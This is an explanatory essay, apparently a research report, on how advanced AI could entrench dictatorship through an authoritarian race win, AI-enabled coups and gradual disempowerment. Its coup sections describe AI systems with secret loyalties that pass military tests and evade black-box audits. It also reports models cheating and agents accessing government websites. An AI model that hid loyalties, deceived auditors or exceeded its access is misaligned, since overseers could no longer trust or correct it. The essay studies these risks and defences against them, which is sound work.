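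To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep its yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million, and no argument about unknown inventions can show that the risk would be that low. But the reply does show that past upheavals are a poor guide to a world with one dominant power.

The objection is much stronger if there are several powers. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, finds lock-in plausible but acknowledges that competition between societies could keep the world changing. A dictator with rivals cannot safely stop research, because they would continue theirs, and he cannot count on being first to the next weapon. He might still be safe if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, as MacAskill thinks it could once states had spread to different stars. On Earth, he would have to either reach a binding settlement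 with his rivals or defeat them.

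## An authoritarian state wins the race

People who want America to race usually argue that China's government would otherwise get transformative AI first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning tens of millions of copies of an AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumanely most people will treat others. An autocracy with such an AI would not face those limits. If one country's military owned the AI and nobody else had anything like it, Amodei thinks the result would resemble a war between humans and mice. An autocracy that had this military advantage and no longer needed people to carry out its orders could become a totalitarian dictatorship over the whole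 world.

Four tools worry him most, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*:

- Surveillance: AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications.
- Propaganda: an AI could tailor its messages to one person and keep working on that person for years.
- Autonomous weapons: swarms of armed drones could fight without soldiers.
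- Strategic advice: a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany, could plan a government's diplomacy and wars.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying possible user of these tools. Democracies competitive in AI come second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei puts the party first because China is second only to America in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already runs a surveillance state (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

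Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would prevent conquest, because a powerful AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Other countries would need comparable AI to defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences. He fears that they might never catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next.

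Amodei returned to the subject later in the year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He now gives a rough estimate of the dangerous gap, writing that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He calls AI-driven repression "potentially permanent" but does not mention a world dictatorship. He also says more about abuses inside democracies, and wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. He still wants democracies to lead and to deny chips to their adversaries. But he would eventually let any country join their coalition if it met certain standards, including rejecting AI-powered repression.

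### Ruling China and ruling the world

This argument covers two outcomes that people often run together. The party could become impossible to remove in China, or it could rule everyone.

The Chinese Communist Party already governs China, so to entrench itself it would need AI only for the jobs that people now do unreliably, such as policing protests, watching officials and preserving the regime's aims after the next succession. It would not need to win a race to do this, because an AI that can replace the police can do so whether or not an American company has a better one. Amodei accepts much of this. He warns that even if several powers held each other in check, each could still repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and those people would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. An American victory would therefore save people in China from permanent dictatorship only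 if America also used its lead to change China's government or kept powerful AI out of the party's hands indefinitely.

The party as a whole might not win either. Insiders carried out about two-thirds of the removals in Svolik's figures, and a leader with machines that obey him would no longer depend on insiders. Most of the party's roughly 100 million members could then lose whatever influence they have. Senior officials therefore have a selfish reason to keep an AI-run army out of one man's control, although they may find it dangerous to say so.

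To rule the world, China's leaders would have to do much more:

- They would have to take the lead in AI and keep it long enough to use it. Caplan doubted that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself.
- They would have to turn better software into military power. An AI can be copied in minutes, but drones need factories, metals and electricity.
- They would have to disable or neutralise the nuclear forces of several countries almost perfectly, because one surviving missile submarine could destroy many Chinese cities.
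- They would have to want world rule enough to risk a nuclear war for it.
- After winning, they would have to police billions of foreigners and stop anyone else from building a rival AI.

They could avoid some of this if their rivals expected to lose and gave in. They might also spread dictatorship without conquering anyone. Anthropic says in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that the Chinese Communist Party's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. Such exports could lead to many permanent dictatorships independent of Beijing.

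### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps China's government control its people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The researchers identified 9,267 episodes of unrest, including protests, demands and threats, across China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They then searched about three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI.

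When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had unrest, its police and other security agencies bought more facial recognition the next quarter. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. This is a modest response to a large rise in unrest, because one standard deviation was about 18 episodes in a quarter, while the average prefecture had 2.4.

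Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the spending, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the test using only the unrest that they could predict from the weather, for example from local thunderstorms on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Because police spending can't affect the weather, a link in this test is more likely to mean that unrest drives purchases. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

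Beraja and colleagues used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the lower unrest was probably not just a side effect of living in a more modern place. One weakness is that the data come from news reports in a heavily censored country, though they reply that the censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone.

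The most important result for permanent dictatorship is that agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, real case of a regime replacing some of the people it relies on, but it is far from a regime that needs nobody. Local unrest of this kind is also a much easier test than a national uprising or a plot in the Politburo.

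Repression also helped the firms. Within two years of its first contract with security agencies in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products than before, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers, and firms became three times as likely to start exporting. This is evidence against the idea that a repressive state must fall behind in technology. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

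More recent work suggests that the tools are much the same everywhere. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly with the type of regime. They compared six AI systems across ten stages, from the original idea to the current state. The systems were licence-plate readers in America, facial-recognition vans in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia.

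They found such features in democracies and autocracies alike, though in different combinations. Law enforcement used data that the state had collected for other purposes, the law did little to deter misuse, and the people meant to oversee a system often failed to do so. Six cases are too few to establish how common these problems are, and Sania and colleagues did not measure whether any system reduced dissent. Still, a democracy that won the race would have these tools too. If the tools are this similar across regimes, a democracy's courts, press and elections must be most of what stops it from using them as China does.

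### How close China is

Recent estimates of China's lag range from about four to nine months, and in May Anthropic put it at "at least several months". The gap in hardware is much larger. According to an analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites found that if America tightened its export controls, it could have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

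According to Anthropic, Chinese labs keep close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping all this. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of being overconfident and unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

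If Anthropic is right about distillation, though, China is less likely to win than you might guess from a gap of a few months. A lab that keeps up by copying will find it hard to overtake the lab it copies. To get ahead, China would probably need a new method, a theft followed by faster development, or a halt in America. China might also benefit more from a slightly worse AI than America does from a better one, by putting it to use sooner, which Anthropic considers a real possibility.

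### What the two governments say

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. In May they discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called on China and America to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but America had tightened its chip export limits just before the meeting. The two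 sides left that dispute unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The most relevant promise came from the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would help prevent a permanent dictatorship if it kept many soldiers in a position to refuse an order, but not if the only human involved were the dictator. Xi's phrase "human control" has the same gap. It rules out an AI that disobeys everyone, but not an army of drones that obeys one man.

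China's official position is friendlier to cooperation than people who talk only of a race tend to suggest, but it addresses a danger other than permanent dictatorship. It is also easy for a government that is behind to call for cooperation, because any limit on the leader helps it catch up. Anthropic points out that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that its army has bought AI to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

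### Repression at home and ambition abroad

In a critique of Amodei's essay, the American magazine Current Affairs objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and does not make that government a threat to others. Amodei says that the people most likely to suffer from the party's AI are Chinese. Mowshowitz also finds the step from repression at home to power abroad odd, since countries have used almost every technology to gain power over one another. He thinks the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

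The critics are right that an authoritarian state does not necessarily seek to conquer others. Hitler's Germany tried to conquer its neighbours, while Franco's Spain and Communist Albania did not. But a ruler who wants permanence has a motive for expansion that an ordinary dictator lacks, because, as Caplan argued, freer neighbours are a lasting danger to him. Even a cautious ruling party might decide that it would never be safe while such neighbours existed, although it might settle for a treaty that guaranteed its rule. A lead in AI could also outlast the leaders who won it, so what Xi or an American president wants today is weak evidence of what a successor would do with it.

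Another objection is that the fear of China helps cause the race. Amodei writes that democracies should match and outclass autocracies militarily, and that democratic intelligence services should "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who read this would have good reason to race even if he wanted only to keep the power he already had. Americans would then take China's racing as proof of the ambition they feared.

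This is a serious drawback of the argument, but fear is only one cause of the race. Two governments that trusted each other completely would still want the money AI could bring. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that AI's economic and military value gave both countries a rational reason to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger.

### What racing or pausing would change

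Racing makes it less likely that China reaches transformative AI first, and so less likely that the Chinese Communist Party rules the world. It does little to stop the party from entrenching itself at home, and may hasten it. If Chinese labs learn by copying American models, every American advance also speeds up Chinese AI a few months later. Anthropic warns that a close race would also push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The winner might then lose control of its own AI.

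Export controls don't have these drawbacks to the same degree, because they slow China down without requiring America to speed up. Mowshowitz supports them but opposes the race and Amodei's adversarial framing of it. A lead of 12 to 24 months would also be worth more to a country that used some of it for safety than to one that kept racing. But the controls make China's leaders more suspicious, which could make an agreement harder to reach.

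If America paused alone, it could lose its lead within months. Amodei wrote in January that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that nobody had a way to make them stop. A lone pause would also slow China if its labs depend on copying American models, so the lead might last somewhat longer than the gap suggests. But nobody knows how much longer, so a long pause alone would be a gamble. Amodei has since moved some way towards slowing down, as he showed in his September essay on pacing the frontier.

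An agreed pause would stop both countries from getting the AI that either kind of permanent rule requires. Whether they would agree depends partly on how much each values winning. Suppose a government values a joint pause at 4, a race between both countries at 2, and pausing alone at 0. If it values racing alone at 5, it should race whatever the other side does. If it values racing alone at only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its AI, it should pause if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other side will too. Evidence of danger can therefore encourage a pause by making winning alone less attractive, and reliable inspections can help by making each side more confident that the other will pause.

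Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce such a deal. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of his essay replied that training powerful AI needs large data centres and chip factories, which are hard to hide. Another expected people to disguise AI by spreading it over many sites, and doubted that a slowdown starting now would stay stable for more than five to ten years.

Even a pause that held might only delay dangerous AI. The first reader used estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold. If governments froze computing power but algorithms kept improving, a five-year wait for dangerous AI would become about twelve years. A one-year wait would become a little over two years, or less if AI were already speeding up research on algorithms.

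During an agreed pause in AI development, China's Communist Party would still need soldiers who could refuse to shoot and officials who could plot against it. Xi is 73, so a pause of ten or fifteen years would probably force the party through at least one succession while it still depended on these people. The pause would not end repression, though. The police would keep their cameras and facial recognition, and the party would keep its monopoly on power.

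## A small group seizes power inside a democracy

Soldiers who can refuse orders also protect democracies. An American victory in the AI race might keep the strongest AI away from the Chinese Communist Party and still give a few Americans an army and a civil service that never refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how such people could take over their own country. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

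The AI in this scenario surpasses top human experts at weapons research, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. The danger exists even if alignment is unsolved, because a plotter might seize power using AI that only seemed loyal and then lose it to the AI. To rule permanently, he would need AI that really was aligned to him. In *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the work, Davidson calls the risk comparable in importance to an AI takeover but much more neglected.

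### Why coups have needed so many helpers

Military officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson explains coups using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each wants to be on the winning side and tries to guess what the others will do. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Soldiers may all back the government or all accept the plotters, in either case because each expects the others to do the same.

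Plotters succeed by getting the army to obey them instead of the government, which is why they have so often seized radio stations and announced that they had already won. A tenth of the army can be enough, even if most of the rest dislike the new ruler, because it is dangerous for soldiers to ask each other what they really think.

The same logic protects a healthy democracy. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too, so they would probably report an officer who proposed a coup. As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 50 helpers and each has a 5% chance of giving it away. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With three helpers, it is about 86%. People influence each other, so the true odds would be different, but a plot with fewer helpers is much less likely to be exposed.

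Plotters also need cooperation after they win. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because widespread discontent kept the military from making the country function. If AI could have done the work of the people who had stopped cooperating, the officers might have stayed in power. With such AI, a ruler could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

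### AI workers loyal to one person

Forethought does not expect armies and governments to buy AI that obeys one person in everything. Most people would want it to follow the law, and the public would watch military AI closely. But there are several ways it could become too loyal to the head of an institution:

- A company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, because managers think that ethical limits would slow the work. Some steps towards a coup may be legal.
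- An army facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry. The robots follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict.
- A popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential orders first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and the courts let it go ahead.

It is also hard to decide what a military AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal. It would be a mistake for the AI to do nothing until people have sorted the matter out, even though that seems cautious. In Davidson's example, 10% of the machines secretly obey a plotter, and the plotter wins because the other 90% do nothing.

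Stopping a coup, then, would require some machines to refuse, and perhaps resist, a commander who insisted that his orders were legal. Many people would hesitate to give weapons that much judgement, and people worried about misalignment most want to avoid an army of machines that decide when to disobey. Human soldiers have always been able to disobey, but no single flaw could make all of them misuse that freedom at once.

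### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The AI would do its job well and pass its tests until that person or group needed it. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, an employee or a foreign government could also try to instill a secret loyalty.

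Secretly making a major AI system loyal to one person would be very difficult today, because the work requires many skilled people and one of them would probably notice. That protection disappears once AI does the research. An executive could then order the AI systems doing the research to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually one of them might design or control an army's weapons. Even a very careful inspection by the army might come too late, because the AI that built the weapons, and perhaps the AI that helped inspect them, would already be loyal to the executive.

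### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

Even if no army used AI soldiers, a few people could gain a huge advantage by keeping the best AI systems for themselves. Forethought calculates that if AI became as efficient as the human brain, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Because each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers, more than the whole human workforce. Robots would add physical labour. One 2025 estimate put the cost of running a humanoid robot at roughly $18 an hour, and mass production might bring that below $1.

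Someone who controlled all this could secretly develop weapons, break into other people's military systems, or get better political advice than any opponent. He could also use it to obtain the other two advantages, for example by planting secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Forethought expects access to AI to become more concentrated as costs rise and AI speeds up the leading company's research. Inside each company, staff may lose access to the most dangerous systems for sound safety reasons, while the chief executive keeps it. Once AI does the research, the company may not need most of those staff.

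### The case of Nathan Reeves

Forethought combines the three risks in a short fictional story. In 2030 the American government merges the country's leading AI work into one body, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it with very broad authority. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As they approach superintelligence, he starts to fear that the Pentagon will weaponize his technology. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him, and he agrees.

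The military tests the new systems rigorously, finds nothing wrong and deploys them. When the President later tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

| Who could have stopped him | Why they don't |
|---|---|
| The project's researchers | Reeves has replaced them |
| Outside security testers | They can't detect the loyalty, because no one else has AI as good as his |
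| Military buyers | They trust the tests |
| Soldiers | Machines that obey Reeves are stronger |
| Generals | They can't countermand the machines |

Reeves starts out with legal authority over the project and no plot to seize power. He replaces his staff for what could pass as efficiency, and he might believe that he is preventing a war. Nobody has to agree to help him seize power. Of the people on the list, only the researchers have a real chance to see what is coming, until they lose their jobs.

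The story depends on two conditions that a government could prevent. There is only one leading AI project, so nobody outside it is capable enough to check its work, and the military gets all its AI from that project. If a second project had been about as capable, its AI might have found the loyalty. If another supplier had made half the robots, Reeves might have faced a battle he could lose. The story also ends on the day of the coup, when he would still have to control a very large country with many armed people. Forethought thinks AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, but that would take far more machines than surrounding one building.

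### How a race would help the plotters

Armies would normally be cautious about giving weapons to machines. But if millions of AI researchers were improving weapons faster than ever before, an army that spent two years on testing could fall far behind its rivals. Generals who feared defeat would probably treat the risk of a coup as speculative, and they might accept a command structure that gave too much weight to one person's orders.

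A race also gives leaders good reasons for secrecy. If China might steal the strongest system, it makes sense to let fewer people use it or even know what it can do. But this would exclude most of the employees, legislators and outside experts who might otherwise notice a plot.

The same fear could lead a government to merge its AI companies into one project. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. There is also pressure from the left. Ackerman (2026) argued in October, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Public ownership would take power from company bosses, but it would also create Reeves's job if it produced a single project.

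Forethought accepts that merging AI projects into one could have benefits, such as better protection against theft and less pressure to cut corners on safety. But it would avoid a merger unless one was needed to reduce other risks. A single project would have no competitors to check its systems and less commercial reason to share them, and any flaw in its AI would be in every part of the government that used it.

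Finally, a race could turn a small lead into a very large one. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old pace.

When companies compete closely, several groups have AI of about the same strength and can check one another. Competition between countries tends to destroy this protection, because it gives each government a reason to combine its companies or back only one of them.

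### What a pause would change

If governments stopped the development of more powerful AI now, Reeves could not get past the first stage of his plan, because he would still need human researchers and the army would still need soldiers. A pause would also give people time to work out how to detect secret loyalties and what military AI should do in a crisis. Forethought thinks safeguards have to be ready before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and warns that AI might gain this ability quickly.

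But a limit on developing AI would not restrict the use of existing systems. An army could keep automating with them, and a president could keep replacing officials. The same few companies would still own most of the computing power, and conventional coups would remain possible.

A pause that stopped companies from releasing new models but let them keep using their own internally would widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. A pause with a secret exception for one military project would be worse, because it would hold back every competitor that might have checked that project's work.

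If only the leading company paused, its rivals would catch up. A coup by any one group would then be harder, because more groups would have comparable AI. But if the pause lasted long enough, a rival would take the lead, and its managers might be less scrupulous.

### Rules and audits in 2026

AI developers write documents describing how their models should behave and then train the models to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to require AI to obey the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties or help anyone get round a company's security. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes, contains a broader rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. The constitution compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI addressed the subject less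 directly in the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, promising not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes.

Anthropic's rule is meant to give an AI workforce the kind of conscience that has made coups difficult. The idea is sensible but has practical weaknesses. AI models do not yet follow rules reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it analysed sometimes cheated. Much of the work that could help a coup also looks innocent. Finding a flaw in military software, for example, is the first step in fixing it. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep and later review records of how people use their AI, since a pattern may be visible only over many sessions.

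The rules also do nothing if a plotter can use a version of the AI that doesn't have them. Companies have let employees use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, for research and testing. A commenter on Davidson's post suggested that companies could train their models so that no such version ever existed. The reply called this plausible and proposed making special versions for particular tests, then deleting them.

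A rule can't protect against an AI that only pretends to follow it, so someone has to look for hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small AI models with a hidden loyalty to a particular politician and tested whether auditors could find it. Auditors who could only question the models from outside mostly missed it, though knowing whom the model served helped a little. Inspecting the training data worked better, but was less precise when the suspicious examples were a smaller share of the data.

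These were narrow loyalties in models far weaker than the best of 2026, so the results may not carry over exactly. A stronger AI might hide a loyalty better, though stronger auditing AI might also find it more easily. Still, the results support Forethought's advice that auditors should see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. An audit limited to conversations with the finished model would offer little protection.

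### Shared access and the White House Accord

Forethought recommends sharing most of AI's strategic and intellectual abilities as widely as possible, including with opposition parties, so that nobody has a monopoly on good advice. It recommends more care with hacking abilities. The people who protect critical systems should get the strongest tools first, and several parties should monitor how they use them.

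Anthropic did something like this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The company gave access only to a group of partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems. This made it harder for one group to use the new abilities against everyone else. But Anthropic chose the partners itself, and nobody outside the company had a right to access.

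The American government's main contribution is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on September 29. The commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" here is President Trump's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In December the companies agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, and by then each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

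Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the Accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. That could change because the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

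The Accord is a small start on protecting against coups. None of the dated commitments mentions secret loyalties or limits what a chief executive may do with the company's best AI, though an auditor with deep access might still discover a plot or deter an executive from starting one. The government's part in the arrangement is also one-sided, because the director of national intelligence, who serves the President, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. Forethought would include legislators from all the major parties, because the safeguards are supposed to restrain the head of state, among others.

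### Could the government simply stop a company?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the routes that involve only a company leader at about 8% in total, well below the routes that involve a head of government, because a company's managers have no army and their data centres sit on land that a government controls. A state can see a company becoming too powerful and can cut off its electricity, arrest its managers or break it up.

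This argument is strong for the companies of 2026, but it would be weaker later on if a company could hide how good its AI had become. When Forethought published its work in April 2025, American companies had no duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally. Officials may also learn of problems late. Görgen notes that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and Securities and Exchange Commission websites in the middle of the year. Nobody was plotting anything in that case, and a secret army of robots would be much harder to overlook than an intrusion into a website, because factories need land, metal and power, which AI can't hide.

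The government might also depend too heavily on the company to act against it. If one company's AI ran the army's communications and advised its generals, an order to shut the company down could also disable the army. The objection fails if the head of government is part of the plot. A president could supply legal authority and soldiers, while the company supplied AI that would follow orders without question.

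### Rival AI as a defence

Cotra argues that defenders need AI to counter people who misuse it, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If AI can find software flaws, defenders can use it to repair them first, and if one company's AI has a secret loyalty, another company's AI may detect it. Forethought relies on the same idea when it recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, each using AI from a different project.

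For this to work, the defenders need AI of about the same strength in time to use it. They have it now, but Cotra expects the situation to become precarious if AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. Rival systems also have to be independent. If ten drone makers all used one company's AI to design their drones, they would offer no more protection than a single maker. And even if a rival AI discovered a plot, someone with the authority and the force to stop it would still have to act.

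Sharing powerful AI more widely is also risky, because terrorists and foreign enemies might get it. Forethought proposes sharing the dangerous abilities with several trusted groups but not with the general public. This is a sensible way to guard against coups, but it doesn't settle who chooses the groups.

### Who controls the rules

How well a rule against coups works depends on the people who can change it. An article in Lawfare notes that a political constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do this. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, because Anthropic will surely need to correct it. But while the text is easy to amend, an executive who wanted Claude's help with a coup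 could try to change the rule first.

The meaning of "illegitimate" is another weak point. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* calls it extremely unclear how Claude should act when the people with authority over it are themselves illegitimate. Forethought considers several ways to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee or a court, the committee could stage a coup. If it interprets the text itself, a clever plotter may find a loophole. Forethought's most confident advice is to test the rules on a huge number of strange cases before anyone has to rely on them.

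A ruler could even use a rule against coups to stay in power. If he persuaded the machines that his opponents were plotting a coup, they would help him suppress a lawful opposition and refuse to help anyone remove him. Human soldiers can make the same mistake, but they seldom all make it at once.

Forethought replies that rules can be useful even if they can be removed. Many people who would never plan a coup might still take an opportunity to seize power if one arose, and safeguards can prevent such opportunities. A plotter who first had to rewrite the AI's rules, dismiss the auditors and cancel other people's access would give his opponents several warnings. Some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and the government, also need more than one party's consent to remove. Safeguards work best against a company executive or a general. An elected leader with a loyal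 majority could change the law, and then each step he took to escape the control of the courts and the legislature might be legal at the time.

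## An elected leader escapes the checks on power

A president or prime minister already has much of the power that coup plotters would have to seize. He commands the army, appoints the people who run the police and intelligence services, and can expect officials to carry out any order that is not plainly illegal. To rule permanently, he would have to make the courts, the legislature, the civil service and the voters powerless, which he could do over several years without abolishing any of them.

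### Why rulers have shared power

For most of history, the people who held power kept it to themselves. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the research on why some of them gave it up and finds three main reasons, none of which has much to do with generosity:

- Rulers needed large armies, and it was easier to recruit people who had political rights. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers wanted the vote in return.
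- Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more than peasants could.
- Economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth.

Democracies then survived partly because they did well. One study that von Knebel cites found that GDP per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic. Democracies have also won a disproportionate share of their wars and handled information better than central planners did. AI could weaken most of these advantages. Drones could replace conscripts, software could replace educated workers, and inequality could rise if a few people owned the machines. Von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too young to provide much data for testing these claims.

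Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* but gives more weight to the fear of unrest. Carvalho argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots and strikes threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Even a feudal lord depended on his steward, his blacksmith and the peasants who grew his food. With capable AI and robots, the rich and powerful would for the first time have no material interest in whether everyone else was healthy, educated or alive. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case.

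Oil states are the closest existing comparison to a state funded by taxes on AI, because their governments live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes this comparison. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Von Knebel draws a better lesson from the Gulf states, arguing that rulers who don't need their people may still look after them to stay popular, and that such autocracies might be the most stable of all. Their citizens could live comfortably but have no say in how they are governed.

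But Norway also grew rich on oil, and it is still a democracy. It was one before it found the oil, which suggests that easy money does more to keep a dictatorship going than to destroy an established democracy. Pensioners are also a difficulty for the theory. They no longer work or fight, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are afraid to cut their benefits, so people can keep their rights after they stop being useful to the state. Still, anyone who tried to take the vote from pensioners today would need the help of soldiers and officials, who have reason to refuse because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while machines would have neither reason.

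### Losing power without a dictator

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence governments and markets on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because both depend on human labour and thought. In America, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

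If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to companies that did not. Wages would shrink, and people would have less power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could spend their growing wealth lobbying for rules that let them replace even more people. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

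The three accounts differ most over who ends up in charge. Von Knebel expects dictators backed by a rich elite. Carvalho expects a small elite of owners and officials who gain power through a series of short-sighted decisions rather than a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might end up making most important decisions. In that case, a president for life might be a figurehead, and the outcome would be a loss of human control more than a dictatorship.

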